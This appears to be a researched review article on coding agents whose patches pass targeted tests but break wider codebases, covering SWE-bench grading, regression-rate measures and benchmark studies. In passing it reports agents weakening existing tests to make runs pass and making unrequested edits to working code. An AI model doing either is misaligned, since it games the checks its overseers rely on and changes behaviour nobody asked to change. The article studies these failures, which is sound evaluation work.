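# Coding agents that pass targeted tests while breaking the wider codebase

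## How can a patch pass its tests and still break the program?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps, usually to fix a bug or add a feature in an existing program. People mostly judge its work by running tests, but each test checks only a small piece of behaviour, and any sizeable program has far more behaviour than its tests cover. So an agent can make the requested change, pass the tests for it, and still break another part of the program. Human programmers do this too, though a colleague often reads their changes first. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) describes maintenance pipelines in which an agent takes a bug report, writes a change and submits it with no human review. In such a pipeline, the tests may be the only check on the change.

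### Repositories, patches and tests

A repository is a collection of a program's files and the history of changes to them. A patch is a set of edits, such as line deletions and insertions, to one fixed version of those files. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and raises an error if the result differs from the expected one. A test suite is a collection of tests.

Gloaguen and colleagues write R for a codebase, X for a patch, and R ∘ X for the codebase with the patch applied. The result of running a test s on R is exec(s, R), which is a fail if the run produces any error, including a failed assertion or a crash, and a pass otherwise. This result depends on the whole codebase, so an edit in one file can change the result of a test that never mentions that file.

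The agent works in a loop, taking one action, reading the output, and then picking the next. In the setup for *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, the actions are shell commands and file edits inside an isolated Linux container with no network access. In a typical run, the agent might search for the function named in the bug report, read the file around it, edit a few lines, run some tests and submit. It can submit the patch without opening every other file that uses the function.

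### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The standard procedure comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which built 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request (a developer's proposed patch) that the project accepted to resolve it. The pull request also had to edit the project's test files. *SWE-bench* ran the tests in those edited files on the code from just before the fix, with and without the fix applied, and sorted them by outcome. Target tests, or fail-to-pass tests, fail without the fix and pass with it. Regression tests, or pass-to-pass tests, pass both times.

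Grading a new patch then goes like this:

1. The agent receives the issue text and the repository snapshot from before the fix. It does not see the tests that will decide the verdict.
2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch.
3. The grading program takes a clean copy of the snapshot, installs it, adds the developer's version of the test files and applies the agent's patch.
4. It runs the tests in those files and reads each result from the log. A test that is missing from the log counts as a fail.
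5. It compares the results with the two lists of tests and gives a verdict.

Write F for the set of target tests, P for the set of regression tests, T for the developer's edits to the test files and X for the agent's patch. The success rule is:

resolved(X) = 1 if exec(t, R ∘ T ∘ X) = pass for every t in F ∪ P, and 0 otherwise.

The resolve rate is the average of this number over all tasks. The current grading code, documented in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, applies the same rule by calculating the share of F that passes and the share of P that passes, and requiring both to equal 1. It gives a "partial" status to a patch that passes only some of the target tests but all of the regression tests. A patch that passes every target test but breaks a single regression test gets a "no", the same as an empty patch. The code counts a target test that is skipped after the patch as a failure, but it does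 not count a skipped regression test as a regression.

The rule therefore rejects patches that cause damage, but only where the tests cover it. Jimenez and colleagues used the term "Breaking Resolved" for patches that pass all the target tests but fail at least one regression test. Among the near misses they read, they often found a change that was right for the issue but didn't account for other modules that used the changed code. Much of this happened because the models of 2023 were working with only a handful of files at a time. An agent that can search the whole repository no longer has that limit, but it still has to choose to search for the other code that its change affects.

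A patch can break code that its tests don't cover. The median task has one target test and 51 regression tests, for codebases that average about 438,000 lines. The regression tests come only from the test files that the developer edited, and the rest of the project's suite does not run. Passing them therefore rules out damage only in the sections they exercise, although OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that if they pass, "the edit has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase." Later audits have found damage outside the sections that the tests exercise.

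SWE-bench Verified, the subset that OpenAI released with that post, does not solve this problem either. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500. The screening mostly tested whether tasks were fair to the agent. Developers rated whether the issue was too vague and whether the target tests would reject valid solutions. They could flag other major problems in a free-text field, but nobody systematically checked whether the regression tests would catch a harmful patch.

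### A change that breaks its callers

Take a small shop program that keeps prices in cents. Three of its files matter here.

```python
# shop/pricing.py
PRICES = {"tea": 450, "jam": 350, "sample": 0}

def find_price(item):
    return PRICES[item]

# shop/cart.py
from shop.pricing import find_price

def total(items):
    return sum(find_price(i) for i in items)

# shop/shipping.py
from shop.pricing import find_price

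def ships_free(item):
    return find_price(item) == 0
```

An issue asks for price lookups to include the currency, and the target test is:

```python
def test_price_has_currency():
    assert find_price("tea") == {"amount": 450, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The agent edits one line:

```python
def find_price(item):
    return {"amount": PRICES[item], "currency": "EUR"}
```

The target test now passes. But `total(["tea", "jam"])`, which used to return 800, now raises a `TypeError` because Python cannot add a dictionary to a number. If the project has a test for `total` and the grader runs it, that test goes from pass to fail and the grader counts the patch as unresolved.

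The damage in `shipping.py` is harder to notice. `ships_free("sample")` used to return `True`. After the patch, it compares a dictionary with 0, which Python allows, so nothing crashes and the result is always `False`. If no test covers `ships_free`, the whole suite passes and customers start paying postage on free samples.

Both callers relied on `find_price` returning a plain number. That assumption is part of the function's interface, which is what one part of a program relies on in another, including names, arguments, return values, data shapes and shared state. The assumption isn't written in any file in the example, but the agent could have found it by searching for every use of `find_price`. A good patch would have changed all three files.

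Real cases have the same structure, but with more places to miss. *Update from Hell* (2026) studies agents that upgrade a project's library and must adapt the project's code to the changes. On tasks that some agent configurations solved and others did not, it reports that an agent may find the relevant change in the library and still miss affected wrappers, types, helpers or call sites. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that generates coding tasks in bulk, deliberately plants bugs of this kind, which it calls "single-change ripple regressions". Its examples are callers that depend on a boundary condition, an ordering or a default value. These bugs need not involve a change of type, so they are closer to `ships_free` than to `total` and may never cause a crash.

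### Two new parts that do not fit

Now suppose two agents each write a new module for the same shop. One reads orders from text and the other counts the items.

```python
# shop/orders.py, by the first agent
def load_orders(text):
    return [tuple(line.split(",")) for line in text.splitlines()]

def test_load_orders():
    assert load_orders("tea,2") == [("tea", "2")]

# shop/invoice.py, by the second agent
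def count_items(orders):
    return sum(order["quantity"] for order in orders)

def test_count_items():
    assert count_items([{"item": "tea", "quantity": 2}]) == 2
```

Both tests pass, but the combined call `count_items(load_orders("tea,2"))` crashes because `load_orders` produces tuples and `count_items` needs dictionaries. Fixing that exposes a second mismatch, since the quantity is the text `"2"` rather than a number. Version control doesn't flag the problem, because it reports a merge conflict when two patches edit the same lines, and these two agents edited different files.

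Each agent made up the sample data for its own test, so each test contains the same assumption as the code it checks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* about tests that agents generate while fixing a bug, which can share the misreading that shaped the patch. An integration test, which passes only when separately written parts work together, would expose the mismatch. Here a single line would be enough, `assert count_items(load_orders("tea,2")) == 2`, but neither agent was responsible for writing it.

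The two examples contain three different problems, which people easily run together:

| What goes wrong | Did it work before? | What exposes it | Verdict under the SWE-bench rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` crashes | Yes | An existing regression test | Unresolved, if the grader runs that test |
| `ships_free` gives a wrong answer | Yes | A test that nobody has written | Resolved |
| `load_orders` and `count_items` do not fit | No, neither existed | An integration test | Resolved, unless a target test joins the two |

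*SWE-Hub* also plants "co-modification" regressions, in which edits to several existing modules are each reasonable alone but conflict with one another, as when someone migrates only half of a program to a new format. The cause resembles the one in the orders example, but here the modules worked together before the edits, so an old test may already cover the combination.

### The same problem before language models

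Researchers in automated program repair studied this problem long before language models wrote patches. They called it overfitting, meaning that a patch passes the tests used to produce it but fails others. The early tools took a program with a failing test, tried many small edits, and kept one that made the suite pass. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) called such a patch "plausible", whether or not it was correct. GenProg, the best known of the tools, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found a correct patch for only 2. For 37 of the 55, the patches did not produce the right outputs even on the tool's own tests, because some of those tests checked only whether the program exited normally. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality.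 In the same year, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy versions of small student programs, each with two independent test suites. They gave repair tools one suite and tested the resulting patches on the other. The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite had not covered, as did the students' own fixes.

A patch is "plausible" only relative to a particular test suite. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only shrink the subset that passes. Whether a newly rejected patch is faulty depends on whether the added tests have the right expected outputs, which are easier to get for regressions than for other faults. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) divides a program's possible inputs into those it handles wrongly, I_bug, and those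 it handles correctly, I_correct. A patch can repair only part of I_bug (incomplete fixing), break something in I_correct (regression introduction), or do both.

Yu and colleagues then gave a repair tool extra tests from a program that ran the unpatched code and recorded its answers. These tests reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where regressions had been a problem, but did very little for incomplete fixes. The unpatched code's answers are right on I_correct, so tests built from them can catch regressions, but its answers on I_bug are wrong. Recorded answers could likewise have protected `ships_free`, but they can't help with `load_orders` and `count_items`. The two never worked together in an earlier program, so someone has to decide what the combined result should be.

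### Why splitting a task makes it worse

Long jobs are usually split into subtasks, for several agents in parallel or for one agent in sequence, and each subtask is often scored by its own checks. If the patches are X₁ to Xₙ and the checks are C₁ to Cₙ, then in the sequential case the score for subtask i comes from running Cᵢ on the codebase just after Xᵢ is applied. The user gets the program with all the patches applied, R ∘ X₁ ∘ … ∘ Xₙ, and the scores alone do not show how that program behaves. A later patch may have broken something that C₁ confirmed. And if no check runs two parts together, both can pass their own checks despite a mismatch like the one between tuples and dictionaries.

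*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on one repository, without access to the earlier conversations. For every model, regressions were the most common kind of first failure in a chain, at 37 to 55% of first failures. These percentages don't measure how often requests fail. In 1,251 cases a regression broke a test that protected existing behaviour, and in 1,111 of these the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agents were mostly breaking their own previous work rather than the original program. In one chain, the agent decided that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", redesigned the code, and broke two tests from a request it had itself completed.

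The agent had never seen those tests, and a score for the new request alone would not have included them. If such scores are also used as the reward in training, the agent gets full reward for a patch that undoes its earlier work. With parallel parts, it is also unclear which score should drop. `load_orders` and `count_items` each do what their own test requires, and a programmer could repair the program by changing either one.

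## How often do agents' patches break behaviour that worked before?

Researchers count regressions in two ways. The test-level regression rate is the share of regression tests that fail after a patch. The patch-level regression rate is the share of patches that break at least one regression test. For n patches, where patch i faces mᵢ regression tests and breaks bᵢ of them:

test-level rate = (b₁ + … + bₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

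patch-level rate = (number of patches with bᵢ ≥ 1) / n

### Why the two rates can disagree

Suppose two agents write 100 patches each, and every patch faces 400 regression tests. These numbers are invented.

| | Patches that break something | Tests broken | Patch-level rate | Test-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 of 100 (it breaks 300 tests) | 300 of 40,000 | 1% | 0.75% |
| Agent B | 30 of 100 (each breaks one test) | 30 of 40,000 | 30% | 0.075% |

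Agent A looks ten times worse by the test-level rate and thirty times better by the patch-level rate. A team that has to deal with every bad patch will probably care more about the patch-level rate. The test-level rate is a poor measure of severity, because a misspelt name can make 300 tests fail and take a minute to fix, while a single failing test may be the only sign that customers are paying the wrong price.

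The patch-level rate also depends on the number of regression tests. If every test had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking, a patch would break at least one about 5% of the time with 51 tests (the SWE-bench median) and 33% of the time with 400. Real failures cluster, so the true effect is weaker, but comparing rates across benchmarks still requires caution.

The regression rate also depends on which patches are counted. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change over several stages, defines a "pure regression rate" that covers only runs whose final code passes all the target tests. Suppose 40 of 100 patches pass their target tests, and 4 of those 40 break existing behaviour, as do 20 of the other 60. The patch-level rate is then 24% (24 of 100), and the pure regression rate is 10% (4 of 40). The pure rate is closer to what a user experiences, because people are unlikely to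 merge a patch that visibly fails its target tests.

### Rates on recent benchmarks

In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) ran seven agents in April 2026 and measured how often the agents' patches broke existing behaviour. All 199 tasks come from one codebase, Scorch, a framework of about 11,000 lines of Python that compiles operations on tensors (multi-dimensional arrays of numbers). Of these tasks, 194 add a feature and 5 restructure existing code. Scorch suits the purpose because its developers maintain tests that feed random inputs through each operation and compare the output with a trusted reference, usually the PyTorch library. TensorBench's grader runs the whole test suite, unlike SWE-bench's. Many operations share the same compiler code, so a mistake there tends to show up in many tests.

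There are no hidden tests for the new features. The agent writes its own, and a run passes if every old and new test passes. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the new feature is correct, but fairly good evidence that the old behaviour still works. An agent could cheat by weakening an old test, so Yan and Kjolstad had two language models check for this. The models flagged it in at most 1.8% of any agent's judged runs.

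Each run ends in one of three ways. The last column below is what remains of the 199 runs after subtracting the other two.

| Agent | Passed | Broke an existing test | Failed without breaking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 85 (42.7%) | 54 (27.1%) | 60 (30.2%) |
| Claude 4.7 | 129 (64.8%) | 32 (16.1%) | 38 (19.1%) |
| Codex 5.3 | 72 (36.2%) | 56 (28.1%) | 71 (35.7%) |
| Codex 5.4 | 77 (38.7%) | 73 (36.7%) | 49 (24.6%) |
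| Codex 5.5 | 117 (58.8%) | 47 (23.6%) | 35 (17.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 63 (31.7%) | 89 (44.7%) | 47 (23.6%) |
| Qwen3 | 44 (22.1%) | 90 (45.2%) | 65 (32.7%) |

Claude 4.7 improved on Claude 4.6 in every column. The Codex agents, which run OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, improved less evenly. Between 5.3 and 5.4, the pass rate rose slightly, but the share of patches that broke something rose by almost nine percentage points. Both could rise because a run can fail either by failing its new tests or by breaking an old one. Codex 5.4 had 22 fewer runs that failed only their new tests and 17 more that broke an old test, so 5 more runs passed.

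I would not read too much into that one step, though.

With one run per task, a gap of 17 tasks out of 199 could just barely be due to chance. Patch length doesn't explain the pattern, even though a longer patch has more chances to break something. The median successful patch grew from 485 changed lines with Codex 5.3 to 591 with 5.4 and 693 with 5.5, but 5.5 broke the least of the three.

Codex 5.5 also had the most runs, 19, in which every test the agent wrote passed but an existing test broke. Anyone relying only on the agent's own tests would have accepted these patches.

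Every task description included an instruction not to run the test suite. Nothing enforced this, but only 33 of Claude 4.7's 129 passing runs used the test tool. The rates therefore mostly describe agents working without a check they would normally have. They also come from a single codebase with unusually dense tests, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages in, say, a web application.

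*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 120 tasks that each require changes in at least two related repositories. It reports the share of repositories in which every regression test still passes. Each repository gets its own set of edits, so subtracting that share from 100% gives roughly the share of patches that break at least one regression test. This rate was 9.05% for both Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI. It was 14.93% for GPT-5.6-sol in Claude Code, so the software around the model matters too. All seven setups had higher rates when adding features than when fixing bugs. For Opus 5, the rates were 14.16% and 3.70%.

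Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest overall regression rate (4.07%), but it also solved the fewest tasks (10.83%). In about half of its failures, it worked out what to change but never delivered the change. An agent can't break existing behaviour if it doesn't edit the code, so a low regression rate means little without the resolve rate.

The two ways of counting also give conflicting results on these real patches. DeepSeek V4 Pro damaged more repositories than Opus 5 (14.93% against 9.05%) but broke a smaller share of the tests (3.60% against 7.25%). For most of the agents, regressions were rarely the only fault in a failed task. More often, some of the requested work was missing. But the risk of damage accumulates over long jobs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, even Claude Opus 5.5 broke a previously passing test in 22.9% of its runs through 20 consecutive requests.

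### Patches that look finished

A patch that fails its target tests is easy to reject, whatever else it breaks. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined patches that had already passed a test, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment separates kinds of failure that most benchmarks combine.

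Ahmed and colleagues used a repair pipeline called Agentless to write a patch for each task, and a test generator called e-Otter++ to write a test from the same issue text. They then ran the benchmark's withheld tests on the patches that passed the generated test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of 229 patches failed (21.8%), and with GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%).

These failures include incomplete fixes as well as regressions. The failure rates cover only patches that had passed a generated test, and Wu and colleagues warn against comparing such figures with a resolve rate over all tasks.

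When a patch failed the generated test, Ahmed and colleagues let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests. In one task from Django, a web framework, the admin pages displayed JSON values in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The revised patch converted each value to JSON and showed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test, but the withheld test includes a value that JSON cannot represent and requires Python's notation for it. The old code apparently handled that case correctly, so the patch broke it. SWE-bench would still record a failed target test and no regression, because the same test function also checks the new behaviour.

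A further experiment comes closer to measuring regressions alone. Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the benchmark's own target tests and let them revise their patches until they passed. Among the patches that passed, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) failed the regression tests.

Running the existing tests helps only partly, because some requests change old behaviour on purpose. Agentless can run the repository's suite, but it has no reference for which tests should still pass after the fix. SWE-bench uses the developer's solution to identify them. An agent working on a new issue has to decide whether a failing old test means the patch broke something or the test needs updating.

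### How the damage happens

The simplest way for a patch to break working behaviour is to change a function without updating its callers, as in the `find_price` example. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) documents this for large refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 edited about as many files as the reference solution on changes of up to around five files, but far fewer on larger ones. The test suite could then fail even when the central logic was right, because the dependent code no longer matched it. The file counts don't show whether the agents never opened the other files or opened them and saw no need for a change.

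A patch can also fail many tests at once by removing a name that other code still uses. For example, an agent might rename `find_price` in `pricing.py` but forget to update `cart.py`, which imports it by the old name. Python then raises an error when anything imports `cart.py`. A test file that imports it cannot load, so none of its tests run, even those unrelated to prices. Tests that don't run count as failures, so one such patch can break 300 tests.

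*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a related case. An agent had to make CronTab, a piece of scheduling code, work under Python 3, and its edits left some names undefined that the developers' version handled. When later asked to accept `sun` as the end of a range of weekdays, an agent succeeded on the developers' version. On the version with the earlier edits, 8 of 10 tests failed with a `NameError` in code unrelated to the request.

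Agents also change function signatures, the names and parameters that callers rely on. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched for such changes in Python pull requests, using a tool that compares the code before and after each edit and looks for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. The tool found at least one pattern in 3.45% of the agents' file edits and 7.40% of the humans'. It found at least one in 11.3% of the agents' pull requests and 21.18% of the humans'.

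Agents do better on both measures, but the human pull requests were much larger, with about 36 file edits each against about 5 for the agents, and people may take on more of the work that requires changing an interface. On maintenance work, agents had higher breaking-change rates than humans, at 6.72% against 4.36% for refactoring and 9.35% against 4.95% for routine chores. The refactoring result is concerning because refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. Ferdous and colleagues call these *potential* breaking changes because the tool doesn't check whether anyone uses the function. It also counts deliberate, well-announced changes the same as accidental ones.

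An agent can also put working code at risk by editing it when no change is needed. Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark, FixedBench, to measure this. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, although agents could edit tests, comments and documentation. Across five models, the agents changed the code in 35 to 65% of cases.

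The wording of the instructions strongly affected whether agents left the code alone when the reported bug was already gone. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly made no changes in 65.0% of runs, and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When Gloaguen and colleagues told the agents to reproduce the bug first, and to report back without making changes if it was gone, these shares rose to 80.5% and 88.5%. Telling them to reproduce the bug without saying that they could stop made no real difference for Sonnet and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's share to 47.5%. This suggests that the agents could often tell that the bug was gone but took the request as an order to change something.

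The new instructions, which gave Sonnet permission to stop, also made it less likely to edit code that still needed work. On 150 tasks where someone had already applied a wrong or partial fix, Sonnet edited the code in only 18.7% of runs, down from 29.3% without the new instructions.

FixedBench counts edits but does not report how many broke a test, so its 35 to 65% figure measures how often agents risked breaking behaviour that worked. Among Sonnet's runs with needless edits, 47.1% included a change with no real effect on behaviour. But 87.1% included a fix for a problem other than the reported one, and those edits can change behaviour that nobody asked to change.

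### Pull requests in real projects

Benchmark results depend on the choice of tasks and tests, so evidence from agents' patches to real projects is also useful. Most of it comes from AIDev, a dataset of agents' GitHub pull requests that Ferdous and colleagues also used. The studies below therefore overlap and don't independently confirm each other. Their data also largely predate the models in the benchmarks above.

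Many of these projects use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the codebase when someone proposes a change. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents, of which the projects merged 71.5%. They also sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 38 of which were no longer accessible. CI or test failures were the main reason for rejection in 99 cases, making them the most common problem with the code itself. Incorrect and incomplete implementations together accounted for 34. The most common reasons overall, a lack of meaningful human review (228 cases) and duplication of other work (142), had little to do with code quality.

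Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. This correlation may partly reflect patch size, since larger patches fail more checks and give reviewers more to object to, although the statistical model included patch size.

CI failures are also an imprecise measure of regressions, because CI can fail over a formatting rule, a broken build server or a new test that the agent got wrong. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 21 rejections to CI failures, some of which were infrastructure problems, and only one rejection to a breaking change.

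In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) sampled 326 agent-involved bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. They found that 59 (18.1%) failed existing tests or introduced new test failures. Only 7 failed to build, which suggests that the code more often had faults in behaviour than in syntax.

The share of an agent's closed fixes that failed tests can mislead unless readers also know how many of its fixes were closed. In the sample, test failures explained 50 of the 91 closed OpenAI Codex fixes and none of the 18 from Claude Code. But projects merged 81.6% of Codex's fixes, the highest share of any agent, and closed only 14.2%. If the sample is representative, projects closed roughly 8% of all Codex fixes because of test failures.

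Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, analysed 61,837 CI runs triggered by agents' pull requests, instead of counting rejections. The success rate was 93.3% for Copilot and 77.4% for Devin, each over more than 14,000 runs. Codex succeeded in 94.4% of 180 runs and Claude in 64.9% of 37, but these samples are too small to rank them with confidence.

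Shah and colleagues also found that repositories with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.34. They suggest that heavy use of agents may make CI less reliable. Another possible explanation is that busy projects have stricter or more fragile checks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing the success rate of human pull requests in the same repositories and whether each check was already failing before the agent's patch.

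## What damage do the benchmarks' own tests miss?

A regression rate counts only failures in tests that were run, and SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developer's fix touched. Those files mostly cover code close to the fix, so the rate often misses damage further away.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark built in the same way, sometimes runs no regression tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Navidrome, a music server, that required each album to keep a list of its image files. An agent running GPT-5.6-sol added the new field to the program's album record but didn't write the script that adds a matching column to the database. The repository's existing tests for storing data then failed with the error "no such column: image_files". The benchmark still counted the patch as resolved, because it listed no regression tests for the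 task and ran only one test, which checks that a directory scan finds `cover.jpg`.

### Running the rest of the suite

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often patches that pass the benchmark's grader fail other tests in the repository. They collected 877 passing patches that three leading agents of the time had written for SWE-bench Verified. They ran every test file in each repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the developer's, and looked for tests that only the agent's patch failed. They reran those tests 20 times with the developer's patch to remove flaky ones, whose results vary between identical runs. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as a ban on trailing whitespace.

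| Agent | Passed the benchmark's tests | Of these, failed another developer test | Of these, behaved differently from the developer's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 of 500 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 of 500 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 of 500 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a developer test that the benchmark had not run. Removing them lowers the agents' resolve rates by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the 68 changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. The encoded data apparently no longer worked with the existing decoding function, and a test in a file that the grader skips caught the mismatch.

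I find these 68 cases fairly convincing evidence of damage. Nobody edited those test files as part of the fix, so the tests are unlikely to favour the developer's particular way of fixing the issue. The 7.8% comes on top of the regressions SWE-bench already catches, because every patch in the sample had passed the benchmark's own regression tests.

### Testing one patch against another

Running the full suite helps only where the project has a suitable test. To look further, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the developer's (the last column of the table). It works like this:

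1. PatchDiff skips any patch that matches the developer's apart from comments.
2. It runs the existing tests with each patch and records the chain of calls from each test to a function that the patch modified. The first function in the chain that isn't test code becomes a target. In the shop example, a test of `total` leads to `find_price`, so `total` would be a target.
3. It keeps up to ten targets, preferring short chains. For each, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
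4. If the tests don't separate the patches and some fail with both, the model gets two rounds to repair them so that they pass with the developer's patch.
5. PatchDiff discards tests that call functions other than the target. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch and keeps a test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

Step 2 limits what PatchDiff can find. A function that no existing test calls directly, like `ships_free`, never becomes a target.

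PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). PatchDiff and the developers' tests mostly caught different patches. Wu and colleagues calculated that 45 patches failed both, 23 failed only the developers' tests, and 215 failed only PatchDiff's.

But a patch can differ from the developer's and still be right. Wang and colleagues judged 77 of the 260 patches against the issue, the code and the test results. They found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke existing behaviour, 6 fixed it only partly, 3 included unrelated changes, and 2 had plain coding errors. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22.

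One of the regressions was in SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects two-dimensional points with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it also reject ordinary points when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which made ordinary points work again but also let through the imaginary ones that SymPy had correctly rejected before.

A typical undecided case comes from the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. The developer's patch and the agent's patch both stop the crash, but only the developer's still gives access to the figure's canvas (the object it is drawn on) after the figure is reloaded. The issue doesn't mention the canvas, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

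The sample also suggests that agents added too much more often than they left something out. In 21 of the 77 cases, the agent's patch differed because it contained something extra, and in only 4 because it lacked something. Faulty additions explained 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. This fits the needless edits that Gloaguen and colleagues observed.

If the 77 are representative of the 260, the share of incorrect patches among all 877 is roughly:

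(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%

The 23 are the patches that only the developers' tests caught. Wang and colleagues estimate that errors on this scale inflate the agents' resolve rates by about 6 percentage points. Their estimate counts every undecided case as correct. Counting them all as incorrect would raise the 11% to about 31%. The true figure could be higher still, because the 594 patches that neither check flagged may also have faults.

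### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff needs a new search for every patch. Another approach is to strengthen the benchmark's tests once and use them for every agent. For *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. When an agent's patch and the developer's patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were too weak.

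They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents on the public leaderboard had passed these tasks with 584 patches, 92 of which (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to tasks already known to have weak tests, not to the whole benchmark. The faults also include incomplete fixes. In one case, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but the original test only covered x and y values that were missing together. The agent's patch still raised an error when just one of them was missing.

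UTBoost also found errors in how the grader reads test results from a text log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description on the next, and the grader had recorded one such description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Correcting errors like this changed the expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed.

With both corrections, 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified no longer passed, and 11 of 45 leaderboard entries changed rank. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo's 54.2%, but the corrections left the two tied at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, 176 patches no longer passed, and 18 of 44 entries changed rank.

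Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, produced much larger changes. Their system finds code near the fix that the existing tests don't cover and writes tests for it. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass all the tests, and adds tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

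Even these stronger tests may miss much of the damage to distant code. To save computation, SWE-ABS looks for untested code only inside the functions and classes that the developer's patch edits. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of what this can miss, from a Django task that changes `escape`. That function makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses in text into links and relies on the escaped form, so a correct patch must handle `urlize` too. The benchmark's tests check only `escape` and never run `urlize`, so the developer's own patch still passed every test after the paper's tool altered the patch's behaviour.

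### What maintainers object to

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, can notice problems that no test covers. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches. The patches covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

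The main analysis compares the grader's pass rate with the share of patches the maintainers would merge. Patches that failed the grader count as rejected. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each patch, and asked them to review as usual but overlook missing tests.

To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged every one. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the grader's pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24, which still meant that maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed. Human judgement of patches is noisy in other settings too. Wu and colleagues cite an older study in which five developers rated each of 189 patches and agreed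 unanimously on only 118.

Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. METR shows the split only in a chart and gives no count for broken code, so the study doesn't provide a regression rate or show that half of all passing patches damage the codebase. The differences between models that METR discusses mostly concern the other two reasons. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, for instance, many patches went from failing the grader to failing only on quality.

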